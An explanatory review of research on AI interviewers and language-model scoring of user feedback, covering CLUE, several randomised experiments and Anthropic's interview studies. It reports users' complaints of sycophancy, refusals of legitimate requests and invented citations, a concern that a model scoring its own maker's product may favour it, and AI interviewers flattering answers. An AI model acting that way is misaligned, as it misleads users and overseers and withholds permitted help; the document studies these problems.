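Across the six target models, the average inferred score for general opinion was 1.97 out of 3, while the average explicit rating was 4.58 out of 5. Both scales start at 1, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives (1.97 − 1)/2, or about 0.49, for the inferred score and (4.58 − 1)/4, or about 0.90, for the explicit rating. On the same scale, the other inferred scores fall between these two, at 0.80 for understanding, 0.68 for credibility and 0.65 for meeting needs.

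Liu and colleagues conclude that users found every model mediocre but rated them leniently when the interviewer asked for a number. They argue that interviews are known to bring out what people actually think.

Leniency probably explains part of the gap, since explicit ratings run high in other chatbot studies too. But the same people gave the verbal answers to the same friendly interviewer, so a wish to please should have made those answers more positive as well. The gap also doesn't appear in the interview about the storm, where the user's answers have a human-annotated score of 3 in all four areas and the user's own rating was 4.5.

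The two scales would produce some gap even if users expressed the same opinion on both. Someone who is satisfied with a few reservations might give 4 out of 5, which converts to 0.75. A model with only three marks available might score the same opinion as a 2, which converts to 0.5. The scoring prompt doesn't define the middle mark, so a 2 could mean either "fine" or "mediocre".

The scoring model may also mistake a short answer for a lukewarm one. CLUE's users wrote fewer than ten words per reply, and many people who are happy with a product just say it was good. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports this kind of error in a hiring experiment where GPT-5.1 labelled recruiters' comments about AI as positive, neutral or negative. A manual check found 52 comments, such as "AI skills", that the model had marked neutral but the researchers judged positive. The published prompt lists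 "AI skills" as an example of a positive comment.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports a similar result for a sentiment classifier built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifier marked 11.6% of a sample of film reviews as neutral, although the test set labels every review as either positive or negative. Its accuracy was 92.4% on the reviews when neutral counted as positive, and 67.6% on tweets, where neutral was a permitted answer. Tweets differ from reviews in other ways, so the middle category may not be the only reason for the drop. Anthropic attributes most of the disagreements to definitions, because its classifier rates emotional tone in the language, whereas the test sets record opinions about a subject, and a sentence can express approval with little emotional tone.

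CLUE's own check can't show whether its scores were too low. Liu and colleagues compared the model's inferred scores with human scores only by rank correlation, which doesn't measure whether one set of scores is higher than the other. If the model always scored one point lower than the human scorers, the rank correlation would still be a perfect 1.

Misfiled answers could lower the general score further, but they can't explain the whole gap. About 29% of the exchanges under general opinion belong elsewhere, and some may be replies such as "None that I can think of", which the storm interviewee gave when asked for anything to add. Even if every misfiled answer had received a 1, the remaining answers would average (1.97 − 0.29)/0.71, or about 2.37, which converts to 0.68, still well below 0.90.

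The results for individual target models offer another test:

| Target model | General opinion, inferred (1–3) | Explicit rating (1–5) | Words per user in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.10 | 4.56 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.06 | 4.38 | 106 |
| GPT-4o | 2.05 | 4.69 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.02 | 4.64 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.80 | 4.71 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.68 | 4.58 | 74 |

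Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same explicit rating, but their inferred general scores differ by 0.42, about seven times the standard error of the difference. Someone who trusts interviews more than ratings could argue that users liked Claude less but were too polite to rate it lower.

The other rows make this hard to believe. Llama has the highest explicit rating and the second-lowest inferred score, while DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest explicit rating and the second-highest inferred score. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.54. Six models are too few to establish a negative relation, but the columns should tend to rise together if both measured the same opinion, with politeness added to one. The general score also fits poorly with the other inferred scores. Llama and GPT-4o lead on understanding and credibility, as they do in the explicit ratings, and Claude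 is only 0.01 behind DeepSeek-V3 on credibility.

Across the six models, the inferred general score tends to rise with the number of words people wrote in the interview. The rank correlation is 0.77, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. Claude's users wrote the least and DeepSeek's the most. We would expect this correlation if the scoring model treated short answers as lukewarm, but people with a low opinion of a chatbot may also have less to write about it.

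To find out which measure is closer to users' real opinions, researchers would need evidence from outside the interview, such as whether the same people chose that chatbot again when they had the option. CLUE collected no such evidence. Liu and colleagues recognise that the inferred scores aren't sensitive enough to rank the models. The claim that users found all of the models mediocre depends on how high those scores are, so it deserves the same caution.

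### How well models agree with people and with each other

Language models often agree well with human coders when the categories are concrete. In *RealityTest* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the ways people try to check whether they are talking to a machine, such as asking "are you human?" or setting a task that would expose an AI. Its kappa with human labels was 0.858. The researchers refined the prompt on one set of messages and measured agreement on another, which guards against a prompt that works only on the messages used to refine it.

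Looser categories lower agreement among people too. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model and two researchers sorted chatbot conversations by the kind of activity they served. The model's kappa with the humans' consensus was 0.743, while agreement among all three coders was 0.605 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The researchers infer from this that the remaining disagreements come from ambiguous conversations rather than systematic error. Kappa alone can't show that, because a model whose errors all go in the same direction can still agree with people most of the time.

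Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) found in *Same Text, Different Numbers* that scores depend more than categories on which model assigns them. They gave seven models from different companies 1,946 transcripts in which executives answer questions from financial analysts. Each model received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and scored qualities such as sentiment, clarity and integrity. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged only 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, the quality closest to what CLUE-Insighter scores, at 0.85, and only 0.32 for integrity.

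More precise instructions did not help. Boustanifar and Mansouri also had the models count specific expressions, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the total number of words. The correlation fell to 0.23, although this may have more to do with counting than with judgement. When two models both reported high confidence in their scores, they agreed no better than usual, which casts doubt on CLUE's instruction to return "NaN" when unsure.

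Averaging the seven models' scores made the ranking of transcripts reliable for ten of the thirteen measures, but the level of the scores reliable for only five. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but still substantially. Models can also agree and still be wrong. Their combined sentiment scores correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words, and the researchers don't treat either measure as the correct one.

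Executives' answers averaged about 3,900 words per transcript, so the exact figures won't carry over to CLUE's one-line replies. But CLUE's average of 1.97 is an absolute level, which is the less dependable kind of result. The standard errors Liu and colleagues report for the scores reflect variation between sessions and between the five scoring runs, but not the change that might come from using a different scoring model.

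### How Anthropic analysed 80,508 interviews

Anthropic used its tool to interview Claude users for a week in December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the analysis, and *Compacting*, benn's newsletter post about the study, quotes further details from the appendix. Anthropic first removed about 32,000 of the 112,846 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", which excluded the people who wrote least, as with CLUE.

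Both projects used clustering. In CLUE, the clusters are the themes, whereas Anthropic used clusters from an initial analysis to draw up a list of categories, and then had Claude classify each interview with that list. Percentages can be calculated from this second pass because it covers every interview, including those whose statements would not have fallen into any cluster.

*Clio*, the paper that introduced an earlier Anthropic tool for clustering conversations, reports that the tool reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. This gives some idea of how well clustering can work, but the same check isn't possible for the 80,508 interviews because nobody knows the true mix of hopes in them.

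Claude assigned each person one main category of hope but could assign several categories of concern, and interviewees had an average of 2.3 concerns. Many people who started by talking about productivity turned out, after a follow-up question, to want more time with their families. With only one category for hopes, such a person is counted as wanting either better work or free time, but not both.

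Counts also depend on how much of the interview a classifier covers. When Claude sorted people's answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% counted as worried about unreliability. A separate classifier, used to compare better decisions with unreliable answers, looked for the same problem anywhere in the interview, and the figure was 37%. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who saw only one could mistake it for the share of users who worry about AI's mistakes.

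Classification errors distort counts of rare concerns more than counts of common ones. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the interviews that raise a concern and 5% of those that don't. If half of all interviewees raise the concern, the classifier flags 47.5%, which is close to the true share. If only 3% raise it, the classifier flags about 7.6%, roughly two and a half times the true share. Researchers therefore can't use precision measured on a common concern to correct the count of a rare one, or to compare a group in which a concern is common with one in which it is rare.

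The appendix, as benn quotes it, calls the classifiers "hand-validated". Anthropic's main article gives no agreement figures, but the company published some for its earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude. Three people labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences, and then labelled 100 independently. Anthropic reports that Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% for whether the user mainly wanted a piece of writing. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, as kappa is. The conversations also came from users who had sent feedback or reported a bug, so they may not have been typical. The figures show that Anthropic considered agreement above 80% acceptable, but they can't be applied to different questions about different texts.

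Claude also picked out representative quotations, and people reviewed them before publication to remove identifying details. This review doesn't establish whether a quotation is typical or whether its category is correct. In its general description of the tool, Anthropic writes that researchers work with it throughout the analysis to validate and interpret the findings.

Claude scored the overall sentiment of each transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted 5 or above as positive. The article first reported that 67% of people "view AI positively". A day after publication, the company changed this to say that 67% of interviewees "expressed net positive sentiment", which is closer to what a model can infer from a transcript.

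A later analysis of the same interviews shows how much scores depend on the definition of each mark. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude scored how much more productive people had become, on a scale where 2 means no change and a task done in half the time scores 5. For changes in speed, the same analysis puts "no change" at 4. The average productivity score was 5.1. The first version of the productivity scale "yielded almost entirely 6s and 7s", according to a footnote quoted in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a hostile blog post. Anthropic then redefined the marks, which lowered the average for the same interviews.

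About 42% of interviewees didn't clearly indicate how productive they were, so the average includes only the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that its inferences about topics it didn't ask about directly could be wrong, and recommends confirming them with structured surveys.

The blog post's broader complaint is that Claude conducted and scored the interviews for a report by the company that sells Claude. The concern is reasonable, since a model could produce results that favour its own maker without anyone intending it. CLUE shows no sign of this, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the sorting there and came last on general opinion. But that is only one case, and the score is unreliable. The obvious test is to have another company's model repeat the analysis.

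### Correcting scores with a small hand-labelled sample

Researchers can also estimate a scoring model's error and remove it. Boustanifar and Mansouri mention a framework by Ludwig and colleagues that combines a language model's output with a small validation sample of texts that people have coded by hand.

Suppose a model scores 5,000 answers and gives them an average score of 1.97. The researchers draw 200 of the answers at random and score them by hand, without looking at the model's scores. On those 200, the human average is 2.35 and the model's is 2.00, so the model scores 0.35 too low on average. Adding this difference to the overall average gives a corrected average of 2.32.

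The researchers could instead ignore the model's scores and report the human average, 2.35. Combining human and model scores is better only if the model's scores track the human scores reasonably closely. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 200 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly as precise as hand-scoring 550 answers. The researchers would gain nothing if the model's errors varied as much as the human scores.

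The sample has to be random, because researchers who check only long or interesting answers will miss the short ones, where the scoring model may well make most of its errors. They also need a separate sample for each target model, because the error may differ between them. If the scoring model scores short answers too low, and Claude's users wrote shorter answers than DeepSeek's, a single correction for all the data would leave a false difference between the two models' scores.

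This would have been practical for CLUE, since annotators would have had to score only 1,200 replies of about ten words each, 200 for each of six target models. The standard error of the difference between two corrected averages would have been around 0.04, small enough to show whether the gap of 0.42 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 came from the users or from the scoring. The annotators would still have had to guess what a user meant by "pretty good", which the interviewer could have asked during the interview.

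## Experiments on AI interviewers

An AI interview takes longer than a form, so it is worth using only if it gets better answers. The fairest test is to assign people at random to an AI interviewer, a form or a human interviewer, so that the groups differ only by chance. Most of these experiments asked about politics, so their results apply only partly to opinions of chatbots. They suggest that people write more for an AI interviewer than on a form. It is less clear whether this is because the interviewer adapts its questions to the answers or just because it asks more questions.

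### Comparisons with written questions

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested follow-up questions in a web survey of 1,800 American adults. The survey asked about the most important national issue, the economy, news sources and the person's job. One group got no follow-ups. In the second group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, it asked for more detail or a more relevant answer, at most once per question. The survey ran in July 2024 and used a model descended from GPT-3.

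Human coders judged the quality of the answers without knowing which group each came from. Requests for detail made answers about national issues and the economy more specific and more likely to include an explanation, but no more complete or relevant. Nearly all the answers were already relevant without them. The average chat took six minutes instead of three, and ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction each got worse by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

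The comparison group got no follow-ups, so a form that added "Why?" might have done as well. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) included such a form in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, an experiment at Ohio State University with 2,243 people. Some participants rated two policies, on immigration and tariffs, and answered the fixed question "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" Others talked to an AI interviewer instructed to ask up to three follow-ups. The interviewed participants wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, making their answers more than twice as long as those to the fixed question. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

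Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, found no such gain. They had 399 employees of a large technology company discuss how AI systems should behave, for example how much weight they should give to safety. Everyone answered three main questions, with two follow-ups each. One group was always asked to elaborate and to give an example. For the other two groups, GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-ups based on each person's answers. One of these two groups also got a warm-up question and a summary to confirm. People wrote an average of 258 words with the fixed follow-ups, and 255 and 242 with GPT-3.5. They were clearly more satisfied with GPT-3.5, at 6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the fixed follow-ups.

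The number of follow-ups may explain the different results. At Ohio State, the AI could ask three times and the form asked once, whereas Cuevas and colleagues gave every group two follow-ups. If so, much of the extra text comes from asking again, which a form can also do. The experiments also differed in model, subject and participants, so this is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving the form as many follow-ups as the AI interviewer.

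The experiment closest to judging a chatbot had people review consumer products. In *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems*, Tanaka and Inaba (2024) had GPT-4 interview people about a product they had used and then turn the interview into a review. A second system asked nine fixed questions instead. When one owner of an electric shaver said he was satisfied apart from a "few minor issues", GPT-4 asked what they were, and he said that small hairs got stuck. An evaluator would want the same kind of detail from a user who calls a chatbot "mostly fine".

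With GPT-4, 27% of people said they would need to rewrite more than half of the review, compared with 38% with the fixed questions. That gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, and Tanaka and Inaba describe recruiting 100 people for each system rather than splitting one sample at random. Participants found GPT-4 more fun to talk to but more of a burden, and several complained of slow replies.

### Clear answers that leave out the reasons

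Cuevas and colleagues also checked what people's answers contained. They divided 39 conversations into 117 segments, each with one main question and its follow-ups. The answers were good by the usual standards, with 87% of segments relevant, 82% clear and 52% containing specific ideas with detailed examples. But only 32% explained why the person held a belief, and 22% contained concrete evidence such as a personal experience.

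In one conversation, a participant said it was extremely important that AI not cause emotional harm. When the chatbot asked for an example of emotional harm in general, the participant said that an AI shouldn't call someone "fat" when they ask for help with being overweight. The answer is clear and specific, but the researchers can't tell from it why the participant cares or whether anything like this has happened to them.

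The fixed questions did no worse on these measures, but the sample was too small to show that the methods were equal. Each group contributed 39 segments from 13 people. Even if the segments were independent, the difference between two groups' shares would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a 20-point gap.

People who have just used a chatbot should find it easier to be concrete, because the interviewer can ask which of the chatbot's replies they mean. This only helps if the interviewer asks. CLUE's users had just finished a chat, but their answers to the interviewer were still short.

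### Comparisons with human interviewers

Experiments comparing AI and human interviewers have been much smaller. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues describe one from a university seminar on survey methods, where GPT-4 conducted five interviews about politics and students conducted six. Research assistants counted every breach of the interviewing guidelines and found an average of 72 per AI interview and 64 per human interview.

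The students and GPT-4 made different mistakes. The students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer to check understanding, and 75% of the breaches in which an interviewer suggested possible answers. GPT-4 accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and 67% of the breaches in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually with praise such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful". CLUE's interviewer similarly welcomed compliments to the chatbot.

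Coders rated answers given to GPT-4 slightly higher for relevance (4.6 against 4.3) and lower for specificity (3.1 against 3.6), but eleven interviews are too few to conclude much from these differences. Participants were equally satisfied with both kinds of interview but found the AI one less interesting, possibly because its voice recording kept failing.

Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI and human interviewers by text chat with 41 students. The AI interviewer was a small model that ran on the university's own computers. Individual answers tended to be longer with human interviewers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents the software and appears to describe the same experiment, reports that whole interviews produced more text with the AI. The AI wrote questions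 much faster than a person could, which left more time for answers. The answers did not differ significantly in specificity or relevance.

In both experiments the human interviewers were beginners. The seminar students had heard a ten-minute presentation on interviewing, and Rogers and Carlsen describe their interviewers as trained non-experts. An AI interviewer that matches them could still be much worse than an experienced researcher.

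### Whether the interview changes the opinion

People may change their opinion when an interview makes them think about it. Austin and colleagues designed the Ohio State experiment partly to test this. One group only rated the two policies, each on a seven-point scale. A second group rated each policy and then answered the fixed "why" question, and a third rated each policy and then had the AI interview. A fourth had the interview before rating each policy, and a fifth had the interview without giving a rating at that stage. After questions about personality and politics, participants rated both policies again.

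People who gave their first rating after the interview were 0.35 points more favourable (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57) to letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. There was no such effect for tariffs. The interview may not be the only cause, because this group read an extra sentence asking them to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through".

The second ratings show the effect on people who had already given an opinion. Some people change their answer even without a follow-up, so the table shows the effect beyond the change in the group that only gave ratings.

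| Effect compared with ratings alone | Fixed "why" question | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| More people changed their immigration rating | 6 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| More people changed their tariff rating | 3 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Immigration ratings moved towards the ends of the scale | 0.057 points | 0.064 points |
| Tariff ratings moved towards the ends of the scale | 0.024 points | 0.045 points |

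Austin and colleagues emphasise that AI interviews made opinions more extreme. The evidence for this is weak, because the shifts are tiny and the fixed question had almost the same effect on opinions about immigration. There is stronger evidence that interviews make more people change their answer. The researchers acknowledge that neither the earlier nor the later answer is necessarily a person's true opinion, since one is a first reaction and the other follows some thought.

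None of these experiments measured the same effect on opinions of a chatbot. The effect could well be larger there, because people have often held their views on immigration for years but have only just formed an opinion of a ten-minute chat.

### Rating before or after the interview

A shift of 0.35 on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings of the six target models in CLUE ranged only from 4.38 to 4.71, so an effect of that size would make it misleading to compare ratings that users gave one model after an interview with ratings that users gave another on a form. The effect may largely cancel out if every model's users have the same interview before rating it.

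CLUE's interviewer asked users for their ratings after they had explained what they thought of the chatbot, so the ratings may differ from the ones they would have clicked as soon as the chat ended.

Asking for the rating first avoids this but may affect the interview, because people may spend it defending the rating they just gave. Austin and colleagues compared how often people gave each of 41 reasons in the two orders, and found a statistically significant difference for 22% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For example, supporters of tariffs mentioned domestic production more often when they rated first, and protecting jobs more often when the interview came first.

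To compare models, users should rate the chat before the interview, so that the interviewer doesn't influence the rating. A developer looking for faults has more reason to start with the interview. Users can also give a rating both before and after, with the two kept separate. The second rating can be better informed, for example if the interviewer asks the woman with the museum plan whether she has checked the opening hours, and she looks them up and lowers her rating because of what she finds.

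### Poor questions and respondents who use a chatbot

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) collected 66 people's opinions of an AI interviewer built on ChatGPT. Half of the interviews were about using generative AI to plan and manage software projects, a topic closer to judging a chatbot than politics is. The study had no comparison group. The most common complaints were generic questions and limited sensitivity to answers, each made by 29% of participants, and 27% said the interviewer didn't go deep enough. The study included only people who completed the process, so actual dissatisfaction may be higher.

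AI interviewers also break their instructions. This happened in about half of the Ohio State interviews, nearly always because the interviewer asked two questions at once. A little over 60% of the people who were asked a double question answered both parts.

Barari and colleagues considered whether participants had used a chatbot to write their answers. They found no sign of it, and neither did the company that ran the platform or the one that supplied the participants. This is only mildly reassuring, because fluent AI text is hard to recognise. A chatbot's answer would not be a user's opinion, but it would probably score well for length, clarity and relevance, so researchers studying user judgements can't rely on those measures to detect it.

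### Typing, speaking and dropping out

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) compared typed and spoken interviews in a larger experiment, *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a typed interview about migration, a spoken one, or a choice between the two. A standard survey on the same subject followed each interview.

The main analysis included 571 people. The researchers lost about a quarter of the sample because participants had to type in an identification number, and many interviews couldn't be matched to a survey. Others didn't finish, especially those who were required to speak. When people could choose, most preferred to type. Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start, and after these dropouts, the people who completed a spoken interview were probably more comfortable with speaking than those who typed.

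People who spoke their answers produced far more text than those who typed, a median of 556 words compared with 222. Typed replies also became shorter after about the tenth exchange. But only 56% of people using voice reported no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of those typing. Some said the interviewer responded too quickly or too slowly. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports similar faults in an early version of an AI that conducted surveys by phone. The AI stuttered and misheard uncommon words, and sometimes it and the respondent each waited for the other to speak.

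People who finished the AI interview rated it as more engaging than the standard survey, and most said it captured their views better. But many, especially those who had typed their answers, would have preferred a standard survey next time. This matters for developers who want to interview the same users repeatedly.

The researchers also nearly switched to GPT-5 as the interviewer, which OpenAI released shortly before the fieldwork. With instructions written for GPT-4o, however, GPT-5 asked too many questions and made the interviews far too long, so they kept GPT-4o for the typed interviews. If a company updates its interviewer halfway through a study, users' answers could therefore change even if the target model has not.

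Drop-out in the experiment by Barari and colleagues was lower, but follow-ups still seem to have increased it. In the group without follow-ups, 43 people left before the end, compared with 88 in one of the groups that had them. The paper is inconsistent about which group this was: in one passage it is the group asked to confirm categories, but in the analysis of each question, drop-out was higher only among people asked for more detail, and only at the first question. If annoyed users leave an interview about a chatbot in the same way, the average rating of those who remain will be too high.

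### Whether people soften criticism when an AI asks

People often avoid criticising someone to their face, and CLUE's users may have held back because the interviewer looked like the chatbot. None of these experiments tests whether people soften their criticism of a chatbot when another chatbot asks about it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view from the 1990s, "computers are social actors", that people apply human social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Those rules would include politeness.

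Barari and colleagues had a chatbot propose categories for people's answers and ask them to confirm each one. Depending on the question, people accepted 92% to 96% of the categories, whereas independent coders agreed with only 61% to 91%. The researchers see this as a tendency to say yes, though the gap may exist partly because people know what they meant better than a coder does. The evidence is indirect because agreeing with a summary is easier than holding back a complaint. No human interviewer asked for the same confirmations either, so the experiment can't show whether people agree more readily with an AI than with a person.

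Other signs suggest that people are frank with AI interviewers. In the experiment by Rogers and Carlsen, only people talking to the AI skipped questions, which suggests they felt less obliged to please it. One participant in the study by Cuevas and colleagues told the chatbot that "they are going to delete you after this". The employees were discussing AI with an AI, but no human interviewer asked a comparable group the same questions.

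In a direct test, researchers could have everyone use the same chatbot, with a fault planted in its answers that users are sure to notice. They would then assign people at random to a form, a human interviewer, an AI interviewer that looks like the chatbot, or one that looks like another company's product. If fewer people mentioned the fault to the AI that looks like the chatbot than to the other AI, politeness towards the chatbot would be the likely reason. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups' average ratings, if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point.

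## Surveys and interviews about AI use in general

People who answer questions straight after a chat usually haven't acted on what the chatbot told them. In a retrospective survey or interview, researchers can ask how things turned out and how much work an answer needed before it was usable. But by then, memories of particular chats have faded, and someone who uses three chatbots may no longer know which one made a given mistake. The largest studies of this kind come from Anthropic, which uses its own model to interview people.

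### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude with instructions for planning and conducting interviews. To plan the interviews, Anthropic's researchers give it a research goal, their hypotheses about the people it will talk to, and advice on good practice they developed with the company's user research team. Claude then drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft. The finished plan keeps hundreds or thousands of interviews on the same subjects but leaves room for tangents.

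In the interviewing stage, Claude talks with the participant in a chat window on Claude.ai for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its questions to the replies. The interview is semi-structured, like CLUE's. But CLUE's interviewer had read the one conversation it asked about, whereas Anthropic Interviewer asks about a person's experience with AI as a whole, including other companies' products, so it has much less to compare the answers with.

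### What professionals said about reliability

In a test published in December 2025, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworker platforms but accepted only people whose main job was not crowdwork. In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general group reported that AI saves them time, and 65% were satisfied with the role it plays in their work.

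The scientists had the most to say about how models behave. Trust and reliability were the primary barrier to using AI in 79% of their interviews, and many of the complaints were about the work of checking its output. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of handing the work over. A mathematician found that checking the output used up the time the AI had saved. An economist wanted help with funding applications but couldn't rely on the AI not to invent things. A user who gives a thumbs-up on first reading an answer hasn't yet checked it, so the rating can't reflect how much work the checking takes.

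One chemical engineer complained that AI "tends to pander" to users and changes its answer depending on how they phrase the question. People are more likely to notice this after asking similar questions many times than in a single chat, so a retrospective interview is a good way to ask about it.

The scientists distrusted AI, but in 91% of cases they still wanted more help from it in their research, even if current products weren't good enough. Asking only whether they wanted more AI would have missed the main problem, distrust, while asking only about trust would have made them look opposed to AI.

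Of the 1,250 participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview itself at 5 or more out of 7, and nearly half gave it a 7. About 97% felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well, and only 11 people would not recommend the format. People were much more critical of AI interviewers in the experiments described earlier. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since crowdworkers have a reason to please whoever pays them, as in CLUE. The scores suggest that people who finish the interview find it pleasant, but the study did not compare it with a form or a human interviewer.

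### The 80,508 interviews of Claude users

Anthropic then opened the tool to its own users for one week in December 2025. People with a Free, Pro or Max account at least two weeks old might see a pop-up in Claude.ai inviting them to take part. This excluded anyone who used Claude only through an employer's business account. After removing the interviews with the least content, Anthropic had 80,508 interviews from 159 countries, in 70 languages.

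According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter post about the study, the interviewer first asked what the person had last used AI for, and then "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The other two questions were whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision and whether it could be developed in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. People most often hoped to improve their work (18.8%), and 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

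None of these questions asks what chatbots do wrong. Anthropic took its figures for people's concerns from the answers to the last one, which is about how AI might develop. Three of the concerns are about the behaviour of models:

| Concern | Share of interviewees | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, fake citations, and the work of checking |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Refusals of legitimate requests, paternalistic filtering |
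| Sycophancy | 10.8% | Agreeing too readily, encouraging delusions |

About 11% expressed no concern. The shares in the table are probably lower than the shares of people who have had these problems, because someone who corrects a chatbot's invented citations every week might well have answered with a concern about jobs, as 22.3% did.

Counting mentions anywhere in the interview, Anthropic found that 29% of all interviewees had seen unreliability first-hand and 8% only expected it. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real help with decisions. Both can be true because people who rely on a chatbot for hard questions have more chances to benefit and to notice its errors. Another 18% described time savings that turned out to be illusory, in some cases because of checking, which one interviewee called a permanent "fact-check tax".

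A few complaints could only have come with hindsight. One American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in the family and should have been more critical. If asked right after those chats, this person would probably have praised Claude's understanding.

With this many interviews, sampling error hardly matters. The standard error of the 26.7% is about 0.16 percentage points, and the 0.9-point gap between overrestriction and sycophancy is more than five times its standard error. But a classifier that missed slightly more complaints about sycophancy than about overrestriction would reverse their order. The shares also describe AI in general, because interviewees talked about whatever products they used. Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products from the answers, so readers can't use the figures to compare Claude with its competitors.

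Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first could have led people to dwell on the positive, and that people may have put less effort into the later questions.

### When self-reports and logs disagree

What people report doing with a chatbot doesn't always match developers' logs. Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which the AI works on a task with the user, from automation, in which it does the task for them. Of the professionals in the first test, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's latest analysis of Claude conversations at the time, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

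Anthropic offers five possible explanations. One is that the professionals are different people from the users in the logs. Another is that they use several products, for example talking through ideas with ChatGPT and having Claude write code, so Claude's logs contain only the automated work. A third is that the conversations look more automated than they are. A user who asks for a letter, copies it into another program and rewrites half of it has collaborated with the AI, but the log doesn't include the rewriting.

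The other two explanations are that people may describe their habits inaccurately, or may perceive their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest. In the interviews, 69% of the general group mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. This could be a motive for inaccurate descriptions, since someone worried about what colleagues think has a reason to describe AI as a helper.

The two figures also count different things, so they could differ even if both are correct. The 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks, so heavy users count for more in the second. Suppose two people have 10 chats each, 8 of them collaborative, and a third has 30 chats, 6 of them collaborative. Two of the three people, or 67%, mainly collaborate, while 22 of the 50 chats, or 44%, are collaborative.

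To choose between these explanations, researchers need reports and logs from the same people. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) has since linked survey answers to respondents' use of Claude. It found that those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. If the survey also asked people to estimate how much of their Claude use is automated, Anthropic could compare each estimate with that person's log. This would rule out differences in people and products as explanations, leaving inaccurate reports and what users do after the chat.

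### Joining a survey, interviews and logs

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) combines surveys, interviews and usage data. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Its interviewer also talked to 535 people about their skills and 578 about their relationships. The researchers matched answers with data on how people had used Claude.

The survey found that people's average rating of their own capability fell over time from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary. Ratings of life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships did not change significantly. The capability rating does not show which abilities people had in mind.

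Most interviewees had improved or gained at least one skill, but 15% said that a skill had deteriorated. People also described different changes in the same skill, which an average would hide. Of 125 descriptions of writing code line by line, 31% came from people who saw it as a new skill, 32% from people who had handed it over to AI, and 17% from people who were losing the skill. 虎嗅网 relays Anthropic's guess that beginners were getting into programming with AI while experienced programmers practised less.

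Anthropic used the logs to test an obvious explanation for the fall in capability, that people had come to use Claude more, and found no evidence for it. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's included clearly sycophantic replies, which the users may not have noticed. Calculated per user, the gap was 6.1 percentage points, or 2.3 after adjusting for the type of conversation. By September the shares had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic thinks may be partly due to its work on reducing sycophancy.

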